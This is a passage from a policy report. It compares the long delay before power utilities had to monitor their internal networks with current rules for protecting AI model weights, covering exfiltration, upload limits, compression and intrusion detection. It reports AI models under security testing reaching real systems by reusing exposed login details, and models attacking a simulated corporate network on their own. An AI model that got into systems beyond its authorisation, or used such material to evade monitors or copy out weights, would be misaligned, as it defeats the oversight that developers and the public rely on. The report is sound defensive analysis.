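In April 2021, the US government began a 100-day initiative to encourage electric utilities to monitor their control systems. By late July, the White House said that more than 150 utilities, serving almost 90 million residential customers, had installed monitoring technology or agreed to do so. That is roughly two-thirds of the country's residential customers, but the number of utilities is less than a tenth of the number of companies on NERC's register, and some of the utilities are not on it. The White House count also includes utilities that had only agreed to install the technology, and not all the technology would satisfy CIP-015. Still, it shows that many large utilities considered the tools usable before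 FERC made its proposal.

Consumers Energy, which already monitored most of its high and medium impact systems, told FERC in 2022 that it had independently decided the investment was worthwhile. This is the account of a single large company, but it counters the claim that monitoring had to wait for better technology.

Tim Conway, who had managed CIP compliance at an Indiana utility before moving to the SANS Institute, took a similar position. He supported the requirement for high and medium impact systems but called it impractical for low impact ones. People who had worked with the equipment disagreed largely about how widely the requirement should apply.

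FERC also offered utilities a financial incentive, as Congress had told it to. Order No. 893, issued in April 2023, lets utilities apply to recover certain voluntary cybersecurity costs from customers on more favourable terms. Internal monitoring is one of two kinds of spending that FERC approved in advance. FERC considered allowing a higher rate of profit on these investments but decided against it.

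The incentive ends when the spending becomes mandatory. This gives utilities a reason to install monitoring before their CIP-015 deadlines, though a cautious utility might wait to see what auditors expect before buying. The incentive came three months after FERC ordered the mandatory standard, so there was no chance to see what incentives alone could have achieved.

### Which explanations fit which years

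The best explanation for the delay from 2008 to 2016 is that utilities were still building their perimeters and had few good tools for monitoring inside them. Both problems eased at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. The nuclear rule shows that FERC could have required detection in these years, but also that utilities might not have finished the work much before 2016.

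The delay from 2016 to January 2022 is the hardest to justify. Control centres had finished their perimeters, monitoring tools were on sale, and two attacks had shown what an intruder inside a grid's control network could do. The lack of a visible attack on a US utility probably explains much of this delay. But SolarWinds, the pipeline directives and the government's push for zero trust all came within 14 months of FERC's proposal, so their effects cannot be separated. FERC's 2023 order describes the gap in detail but does not explain why it lasted so long.

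The longest part of the delay after January 2022 was the three-year preparation period, and the main reasons for it were cost and staffing. Without cost figures, it is uncertain whether utilities needed three years, though this was at the short end of what they had asked for. The industry's drafting and voting took 17 months of the 20 years and affected the content of the standard more than its timing.

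## What rules for AI model weights ask about intruders already inside

The intruder at Larkfield wanted to open a breaker, which operators would notice within seconds. Someone who breaks into an AI company may only want to copy its model weights, which would not interrupt the company's services.

### Why weights are worth stealing, and who might be inside

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4. Running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), so a thief with the weights could have produced at least 15.6 trillion tokens for another $78 million. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but RAND thought a thief might work it out from the weights.

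Developers train many safeguards into a model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also strip these out and distribute the altered model. The developer could not then cut off access, as it can with an abusive customer.

Several kinds of intruder could already be inside a developer's network:

- **A state operator with stolen credentials** logs in as an engineer and uses the engineer's normal tools, much as Volt Typhoon did at utilities.
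- **A recruited employee** already has permission to enter, and may know what the security team watches.
- **A compromised supplier** delivers infected software, as SolarWinds did, or has a support account that someone else has taken over.

### Confirmed cases

RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. Meta was sending its LLaMA model to approved researchers when a copy appeared online in 2023. The second leak was of a Mistral model, and Mistral's chief executive blamed it on an employee of an early customer.

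Public statements from 2025 and early 2026 include an exposed database, a compromised supplier and a dishonest employee:

- **DeepSeek, January 2025.** The security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz's warning.
- **OpenAI, November 2025.** OpenAI announced that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a supplier of analytics software, and exported names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. It said the attacker had not entered its own systems.
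- **Google, January 2026.** The US Justice Department announced that a jury had convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, Ding had uploaded confidential files about Google's AI data centres to a personal account.

None of these statements reports stolen weights. The Google case is the most relevant to internal monitoring, because Ding was an authorised user who uploaded files for about a year. Prosecutors said Ding copied text into a notes program on a work laptop and saved it as PDF files to avoid detection. This method works for documents, but a large model's weights are too big to paste into a notes program.

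As with attacks on utilities, a short list of confirmed cases does not mean that intrusions are rare.

### Three state laws

#### California

SB 53's main duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

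That wording covers a recruited employee as well as a foreign hacker, and the law does not exclude attacks by states. But the law sets no minimum level of protection and does not mention network borders, internal monitoring, the protection of logs or simulated attacks on the developer's network. A developer could comply by writing that it relies on a firewall and background checks, and then doing both.

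Developers may leave details out of the published version to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This is sensible, because a list of sensors would help an attacker, but outsiders may learn little about how a developer would detect an intruder.

The state's Attorney General can seek penalties, but nobody has to inspect the developer's security first. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would have required a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030, of whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

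The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts separately. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and quietly studied it, nobody would be hurt, so the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition unless the agency later used the model to cause serious harm.

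From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A summary that lists no thefts would therefore be weak evidence that none took place.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now very similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same duty for developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from internal or external parties. The amended text from the New York State Senate includes the same condition that a theft of weights must result in death or bodily injury.

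JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a broader definition, apparently from before the amendment. It covered the compromise or release of weights if that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A quiet theft by a foreign state might well have met that definition.

New York requires faster reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer has 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that never detects the intruder has nothing to report. As in California, legislators dropped a proposed independent audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute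 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps the audit and requires largely the same kind of framework. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework's subjects include the security of unreleased weights and the developer's practices for making sure it follows the framework.

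Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audits cover compliance with the law's framework requirements and start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same January date for the duty to publish a framework. If that is right, the first auditors will have very little compliance history to examine.

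How much an audit reveals about intruders will depend on what the developer promised in writing. An auditor can check a promise with a time limit more easily than a promise of "appropriate monitoring", as under CIP-015.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to comply. Georgetown University's CSET notes that the code is voluntary, so a provider can refuse to sign it and show compliance another way. The experts who led the drafting of the code's security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

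The chapter (full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) is much more specific than the state laws. Each company must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. They must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors".

The code does not name states as attackers. A company could try to leave them out by arguing that it does not expect them to attack, but a leading developer would have trouble defending that argument.

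Several of the listed measures assume that someone may already have access:

- Companies must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage.
- They must install endpoint detection software, network intrusion detection, or both, on "all networks and devices".
- A security team must watch for alerts from the endpoint software and respond to breaches in time.
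- People who could gain access to the weights must pass background checks, and the company must periodically test the integrity of its staff.

Among the public rules covered here, the duty to detect suspicious activity is the closest equivalent to CIP-015. But a company can choose endpoint software alone, so it might collect no network traffic. It would then have trouble detecting an intruder on equipment that cannot run the software.

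A company may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change in a report to the EU's AI Office. It must arrange "frequent" attacks by a red team "as appropriate", but the code sets no interval or pass mark. The company needs independent security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate.

The code has stricter reporting rules than the state laws. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. The deadline depends on when the company learns of its model's "involvement" in the incident, which fits a model that someone used in an attack better than one that someone copied. But the code lists the removal of weights from a company's systems as an example of such a breach, so the foreign agency's quiet theft would probably be reportable in the EU but not in California.

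None of these security measures apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. The exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

### US federal guidance

At the federal level, NIST released a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile" on 16 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). Its section on detection covers continuous monitoring and the analysis of adverse events, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. But the profile is optional guidance for all kinds of organisations that use AI.

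The Commerce Department came closer to regulating weights in January 2025, when it issued an export rule that would have restricted sending some of them abroad. That May, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Security levels for weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels based on the attackers each should stop. The levels are recommendations, and RAND stresses that not every expert agreed with all its conclusions.

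| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | The same hackers' highest-priority operations |

The levels make it easier to see which threats a company has left out. A company that aims for Level 2, for example, may have good security against criminals on the internet but does not claim that it could stop a determined employee.

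#### A draft standard for Level 5

RAND described what Level 5 should achieve, and others have since worked on how to reach it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a nonprofit task force that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and security specialists to write a standard.

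The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March. The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. It is meant to enable developers to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

Under the draft, a developer keeps its most important models on a network with no outside connections. The machines that use the weights directly sit in smaller "weight enclaves" within this network and run only approved, signed software. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt.

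Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 million megabits:

- **Over a fast link.** At 10,000 megabits per second, an intruder could copy the weights in about 27 minutes.
- **With a strict limit.** At one megabit per second, the same copy would take 185 days, even if the intruder used the entire allowance.
- **With a popular chatbot.** Sending users a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, requires 32 megabits per second. If the limit were set that high, the weights could leave in less than six days.

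Limiting outgoing data is a strong way to assume breach because it works even if no analyst notices an alarm. But the limit must be far above what the model needs to send out, or the model becomes useless, and far below what a thief needs. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would need other controls if its models were not much larger than their outputs. The chatbot example suggests that setting a limit would be easier for a model that the developer uses only for its own research.

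The limit also does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. The draft therefore requires two authorised people to be present in the protected areas and two people to approve important operations on the weights. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at the higher ones. The developer would rescreen people in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months.

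Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that a private company can investigate its staff well enough to stop a nation-state from recruiting one of them, and suggest that developers may need the government's help. They also ask whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow enough monitoring of employees. Both are among the states that require developers to describe how they protect weights from insiders, yet their privacy laws may limit how closely developers can watch those insiders.

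The draft adds little detail on internal monitoring. It mostly relies on NIST's existing controls for detection and response, because this first version concentrates on things that take years, such as constructing buildings and developing chips. That order is sensible, since a company can buy sensors faster than it can build a shielded data centre.

The EU's code and the draft standard are the most detailed of these texts, and they have different strengths:

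| Subject | EU code | Draft Level 5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Border | Strong login checks and zero trust | No outside connections, and a limit on data leaving each enclave |
| Insiders | Background checks, training and integrity tests | Five sensitivity levels and two-person rules |
| Internal monitoring | Endpoint or network detection everywhere, with a team to respond | Mostly left to existing NIST controls |
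| Log protection | Nothing specific | Tamper-evident logs of checks on the AI chips |
| Testing | Red-team attacks, with outside reviews if the company lacks expertise | Tests of whether data can be removed, as often as the company decides |
| Who checks | The company reports to the AI Office | The company's own security chief or site manager certifies its buildings |

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification would provide meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

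### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that calls for stronger security as models become more capable. The companies revise these policies often, so the date of each version matters.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying a stricter security standard aimed mainly at non-state attackers. It described more than 100 controls covering all stages of an attack, from entry to movement inside the network to the removal of data. These included preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people approve access to model weights.

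The same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. This is the clearest exclusion in any of these texts, and it applies directly to the recruited employee. Anthropic may still have had controls on employees, but it did not claim they would stop the most capable insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

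OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires stronger security once a model reaches a "high" level of dangerous capability. Its examples include restricted access, monitoring and regular audits by outside security firms.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND security level for each of its capability thresholds. It recommends roughly Level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. RAND does not expect protection against insiders until Level 3.

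These policies are voluntary, but if a developer repeats a promise in the framework it publishes under California's law, the developer must keep that promise and must not make materially misleading statements about whether it does.

### Publishing, having and proving

A duty to publish a policy is different from a duty to have a particular control, and neither requires a developer to show that the control works. The texts compare as follows:

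| Text | Publish a policy? | Have particular controls? | Show that they work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Only those the developer promises | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Only those the developer promises | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Only those the developer promises | Partly, through a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| EU code (voluntary) | A summary, where necessary | Yes, or equivalent ones | Partly, through red-team attacks and reports to the AI Office |
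| NIST draft profile (guidance) | No | No | No |
| RAND's levels (recommendations) | No | Recommended for each level | Recommended, through outside testing |
| Draft Level 5 standard (voluntary) | No | Yes, for a developer that adopts it | Partly, through tests and self-certification |
| Company policies (voluntary) | Yes | Those the company promises | Varies, with outside audits among OpenAI's examples |

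None of them sets a minimum share of staged intrusions that a developer must detect, or a maximum time for detecting one.

Illinois will have an independent auditor but no list of controls for the auditor to check, while the EU has a list but usually lets the company decide whether it needs an outside reviewer. A developer could copy the EU code's detection measures into its Illinois framework, and the auditor would then have to check whether it had followed them. But the developer, like a cautious utility, might prefer vaguer promises.

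## Whether the grid's history applies to AI model weights

The CIP standards covered the border of a utility's network about twenty years before they will cover the traffic inside it. People who write rules for AI model weights may want to avoid the same delay. The argument for requiring internal detection right away has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable intruders sometimes get into well-defended networks.
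2. A rule that covers only the border requires nothing of a company once an intruder has crossed it.
3. The first version of a security rule tends to settle on things auditors can easily check, such as firewalls and written policies.
4. Regulators and companies are slow to revise such a rule.
5. Rules for protecting model weights should therefore require internal detection, and tests of whether it works, from their first version.

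This is an inference from the grid's history, not something FERC has proposed.

### How well the premises hold

The intrusions in Ukraine, Poland and Littleton support the first premise. The evidence about AI developers is thinner, since no confirmed case is a break-in that took weights. But developers also have a kind of insider that utilities mostly do not, which is an AI model under evaluation. The model starts on computers that someone has authorised it to use, so in that respect it is more like an employee than an outside hacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, while four companies' models (Anthropic's, Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's) were undergoing security tests, they reached real systems. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing login details that someone had left exposed.

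Good defences still stop many attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model succeeded at 39% of the hard challenges it was set on real software and hardware, up from 17% for an earlier model, but at none in the top "Elite" category. The premise behind internal monitoring is only that some intruders get in, which seems safe to assume.

The gap in the early CIP rules was smaller than the second premise implies. Utilities also had to look for malicious code on their machines and remove former employees' access, but they did not have to monitor the traffic between machines. The premise also assumes that a border exists to keep people out, but a border that limits how much data can leave affects an intruder who is already inside. This matters a great deal for weights.

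The third premise describes a tendency with exceptions. The California and New York laws fit it, because anyone can see whether a developer has published a framework. The EU's code does not, since its first version already calls for endpoint or network detection. The US nuclear regulator is another exception, having required detection in 2009. When NERC finally wrote a detection rule for the grid, auditors could check compliance mostly from documents. The same could happen with a rule on weights that only required developers to detect intruders, so the conclusion also recommends tests.

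The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. FERC called the 90-day interval for reviewing logs unacceptable in 2008, but the interval was still in the text it approved in 2011. On the other hand, FERC approved CIP-015-2 less than 14 months after its order, and the Transportation Security Administration rewrote its pipeline directive after a year. Revision can be fast when there is a deadline or a recent attack. People writing a first version cannot count on either, so they should assume that any gap they leave will last.

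Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion holds only if internal detection is worth its cost for weights when other protections are available. Most of the serious objections are about that condition.

### Stolen weights have to leave

On the grid, a very short message can do harm. A command to open a breaker might take 200 bytes, which a link of 100 megabits per second carries in 16 microseconds, so no limit on the amount of data would stop the intruder at Larkfield. Someone who steals model weights over a network, by contrast, has to send a very large file out of the building.

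Current models can have trillions of parameters, which means terabytes of data, as *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte:

- **Over an ordinary link.** One terabyte is 8 million megabits. At 100 megabits per second, sending it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- **Under a limit of 10 GB a day.** 1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days, even if the thief uses the whole allowance.

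A limit on outgoing data applies regardless of how the thief got in. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. The limit is also easy to audit, because an auditor can read a meter on the outgoing cable but can't measure in the same way whether an analyst would recognise an intruder.

On this view, the grid's history is a poor guide, and a rule on weights should concentrate on the exit.

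#### Whether a useful model fits under the limit

An upload limit has to be high enough to let the model's answers out. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a proposal from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a way to compress those answers. The developer keeps the strong model behind the limit and puts copies of a weaker model, which it would not much mind losing, on both sides. Only the information that the weaker model could not have predicted is sent out, and the outside copy uses it to reconstruct the full answer.

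Under the proposal's assumption that GPT-4 was producing 10 billion words a day, or about 13 billion tokens, its output would be 53 GB a day at four bytes per token. That is more than five times the limit in the example. In a small experiment, the method needed less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the same output would be about 1.7 GB a day, well under the limit.

The experiment used small models and the most predictable kind of output, so a leading model's answers might not shrink as much. The proposal's author, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

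*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable models would only answer short questions from a less capable model. The less capable model would write the full reply to the user.

#### Why the exit is not enough

A daily limit on outbound data delays a theft but does not prevent it. Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years, long enough for an intruder to take about 18 TB at 10 GB a day. The delay is valuable mainly if someone finds the intruder before the theft is complete.

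Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple formula for this. If the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief gets through *T* days unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With an invented 2% chance per day, the results are:

| Time the theft takes | Chance that the defender notices |
|---|---|
| 22 hours | About 2% |
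| 10 days | 18% |
| 100 days | 87% |

The limit therefore makes mediocre detection much more useful. Without detection, *p* is zero and the thief always succeeds eventually.

The table includes a 10-day row because Brown and colleagues found that compressing the weights could shorten a theft from months to days. A regulator should therefore not base a limit on the full size of the weights. The formula may also overstate the odds of detection, because it treats each day as a new, independent chance to catch the intruder. An intruder who looked normal on the first day may look just as normal on the fiftieth.

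Delay alone offers some protection, because weights lose value over time. A thief who needs two years to copy a model may end up with one no better than those anyone can download by then. Delay helps less when a model has dangerous abilities, because it would still be dangerous after two years.

A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone with access to the building from carrying the weights out on a disk. It also does not stop an intruder from running the model inside the developer's own data centre, which Redwood Research considers less bad than theft but still able to cause huge problems. Nor does it stop an intruder from altering the model, and California's law covers unauthorised modification as well as transfer.

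Some detection also belongs at the point where data leaves the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to estimate how likely it is that each token sent out really came from the model. This limits how much stolen data an intruder could hide in ordinary answers.

The objection is therefore right that a first rule on weights should limit and measure the data leaving a developer's network, which the grid's history alone would not suggest. But it is wrong to omit internal monitoring. The rule should also require developers to look for intruders inside the network, because the limit would mostly delay a theft.

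### How much time an AI-driven attack leaves

Internal detection helps only if someone can act before the intruder finishes. The people who attacked Ukraine's grid spent months preparing, but an AI model can work through the night without stopping.

The best recent evidence on its speed is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built for testing AI models. It has strong security controls and no planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and let them attack without human help.

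| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |

The times come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". This matters for a regulator that revises its rules every few years, because even specialists who build these tests misjudged how long the network would hold.

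#### What the missing defenders mean

The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore cannot show whether the models would have avoided detection. The test neither proves that detection is hopeless nor justifies taking comfort from the absence of defenders.

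The test gives a rough estimate of how long an attack takes if nobody interrupts it. An attacker trying to stay hidden might need longer, but the institute regards its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

The test is more relevant here because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold inside, as an attacker would in the situation a company plans for when it assumes a breach. The institute plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in its next version. A version that included defenders and recorded when the first alarm sounded and when someone acted on it would be even more useful for writing detection rules.

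Suppose an alarm sounds as soon as such an attack begins, at a random time of day, and an analyst reads the alarms once every 24 hours. A 15.4-hour attack would finish before the analyst looked in 36% of cases ((24 − 15.4) ÷ 24), and the fastest run would do so in 78%. A team that responded within an hour of the alarm would act before either attack finished. Daily reviews would have been strict by the standards of the grid's first rules, but they are too slow for this kind of attacker.

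After taking control of the network, however, a thief must still copy the weights out. Copying one terabyte at 100 megabits per second would add 22 hours to the median attack, for a total of about 38 hours. Under the 10 GB limit, the total would be more than three months. Breaking in faster would not speed up copying under the limit, although compression would reduce the amount of data to send. On the grid, by contrast, the intruder at Larkfield opened the breaker only 50 minutes after the first clear warning.

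The simulated network was small, with no cloud services or real users. An AI developer's network gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search through.

#### Noisy attackers and automatic defences

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. For now, these attacks are fairly easy to notice because the tools search quickly and exhaustively, which creates a lot of suspicious activity. The centre warns that this may change if future tools put more weight on stealth. It also says that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, which is a reason to maintain the security perimeter as well as internal monitoring.

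Defenders could also use AI to try to match the attackers' speed. David Chismon, a senior official at the centre, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

A simpler automatic response may be enough where data leaves an AI developer's network. Utilities have good reason to fear equipment that blocks traffic, because a blocked message might be one that protects a power line. If an AI developer's equipment wrongly cuts an outgoing link, customers temporarily lose access to a chatbot. The outage is expensive, and more serious for customers who rely on the model for important work, but the developer can restore the service. This suggests that a rule on weights could require an automatic cut-off, which would be hard to justify inside a substation.

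### Other objections

#### Examiners could adapt

CIP-015-1 has to suit about 400 companies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 AI developers. With so few, examiners could get to know each one and change what they ask for without waiting for a new rule. The nuclear regulator set a partial precedent by approving a separate plan for each plant.

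This is a good reason to doubt that AI rules would be stuck for as long as the grid's were. But having few companies also makes testing cheaper. Staging an attack on each of 15 developers every year would take 15 tests a year, while the grid would need about 133 a year even if each organization were tested only once every three years. The argument that examiners can adapt also doesn't apply to the California and New York laws, because they don't provide for examiners.

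#### Isolation may be better value

A developer that can afford to isolate its weights or to monitor the network around them, but not both, should probably choose isolation. The draft Level 5 standard leans toward isolation. CISA's red team exercise offers some support for this choice, because a second login step hindered the attackers more than detection did.

But isolation can fail without anyone knowing. At the Polish wind farm, the attackers bypassed the serial link through an unprotected network port. Monitoring that port could have revealed the mistake. Isolation and monitoring also work well together, because a closed network with a few machines has a simple baseline of normal traffic and should produce fewer false alarms.

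Even under the draft's schedule, developers would not reach Level 5 before 2028, and they need a way to find intruders until then.

#### An early rule may preserve bad practice

Laboratory tests by Sen and colleagues showed that detection tools are still weak in some settings. A rule that named today's tools could force developers to keep them after better ones appeared. The first pipeline directive, which companies found too rigid, had a similar fault.

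The best rule would specify a test and let the developer choose the tools. It might require testers to try to reach the weights from an ordinary employee's account, and require the developer to report how long it took to notice the attempt. Such a rule would not need rewriting when the software changes.

Rule-writers can also borrow from existing standards. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a proposed set of controls for protecting AI development from nation-states, starts from the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud providers that handle secret information. Those requirements are based on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which some commenters wanted FERC to use in 2008. Borrowing does not guarantee good practice, but other organisations have already found some of the problems.

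#### Nobody has enforced CIP-015 yet

Utilities do not have to comply with CIP-015 until October 2028, so there is no record yet of what auditors accept or whether the monitoring catches intruders. Using it as a model for AI would therefore mean copying an untested rule.

This is correct, and it is a strong reason not to copy CIP-015's text but a weaker reason to leave detection out. Whether or not CIP-015 succeeds, the grid's history suggests that a missing requirement can stay missing for a long time. Staged attacks also have a longer record than CIP-015, since British banks have undergone them since 2014. But the use of these tests doesn't prove that compulsory detection would prevent a theft of weights.

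Better evidence is several years away, because the first audits under CIP-015 cannot cover much before 2029. Developers will have trained many new models by then.

### Choices the grid's history supports

If a regulator accepts enough of this argument to write a detection rule for weights, four episodes from the grid's history are directly relevant to its design. Applying them to AI developers is this report's inference, except where someone has already proposed it.

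#### Include the login and monitoring systems

Because FERC's 2023 order did not define the zone to be monitored, utilities will start monitoring their control centres' login servers a year after they start monitoring the networks inside the electronic security perimeter. In 2025, FERC supported the wider zone by citing CISA's red team exercise, because the team exploited a domain controller, and a utility's access control systems typically include one.

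The first version of a rule on weights should define the zone it covers. The zone should include the machines that store or run the weights, the servers that decide who can log in to those machines, and the monitoring system. It should also include the equipment that limits outgoing data, because an intruder who controlled that equipment could raise the limit.

The EU code's register of every device that stores unreleased weights is a good starting point. The rule should also cover copies outside the company, because both of the leaks RAND counted involved copies that a developer had shared with other people.

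#### Keep evidence that nobody has recognised yet

CIP-015-1 lets a utility delete data about any intrusion its software missed. Investigators in Poland could not have reconstructed the attack on the smaller heating plant if the plant had kept only the traffic that someone found suspicious at the time.

A developer should keep summaries of all connections in the zone for a fixed period, whether or not they caused an alarm. It should also keep daily totals of the data leaving the zone over each link for as long as the model is worth stealing. These totals take up almost no space, and a slow theft may be visible only when someone adds up many months of them.

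NERC already suggests keeping monitoring data on an isolated network with separate accounts. For networks that hold model weights, this should be mandatory, without the emergency exception in CIP-015-1. The exception is unnecessary if a system copies the data automatically, because staff responding to an attack would not have to do it.

#### Test from the inside

When CISA's red team tested an organisation whose security CISA considered mature, the organisation barely responded. Paper records would probably not have revealed this weakness. RAND, the EU code and the draft Level 5 standard all propose security tests for model weights, but the code and the draft don't specify how often to run them.

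A rule could require at least one test a year and let the testers start inside the network. European financial regulators allow this when testers cannot get past an obstacle. To avoid risking the real weights, the testers could try to remove an equally large file of random numbers. The developer would record when the first alarm sounded, when someone responded, and how much of the file had left the network by then.

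Such a test is safer than one on the grid because a mistake is unlikely to cause a blackout. The regulator should penalise a developer for skipping the test or not fixing the problems it reveals, but not for failing to detect the intruder during the test.

#### Set dates, including one for revision

NERC met the 90-day deadline FERC set after the Metcalf shooting, but it was still studying another FERC instruction, which had no deadline, 17 years after receiving it. A rule on model weights should therefore set a deadline for each requirement. Developers could start measuring outgoing data and keeping logs within months, but installing hardware limits and rebuilding data centres will take years.

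Deadlines alone do not produce monitoring; 20 federal agencies missed their logging deadline. In 2024, the electricity trade associations asked FERC to support an "abeyance period" if it extended CIP-015, so that utilities could work out how to meet a complex requirement without facing enforcement. A short abeyance period with a fixed end would suit the first round of tests, when AI developers and testers are both learning.

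The rule also needs a date for its review. Two years would be a reasonable interval, but the AI Security Institute's experience with Zero Energy suggests that this might be too long for the parts that describe what an attacker can do. The regulator could update those parts every year and leave the rest alone.
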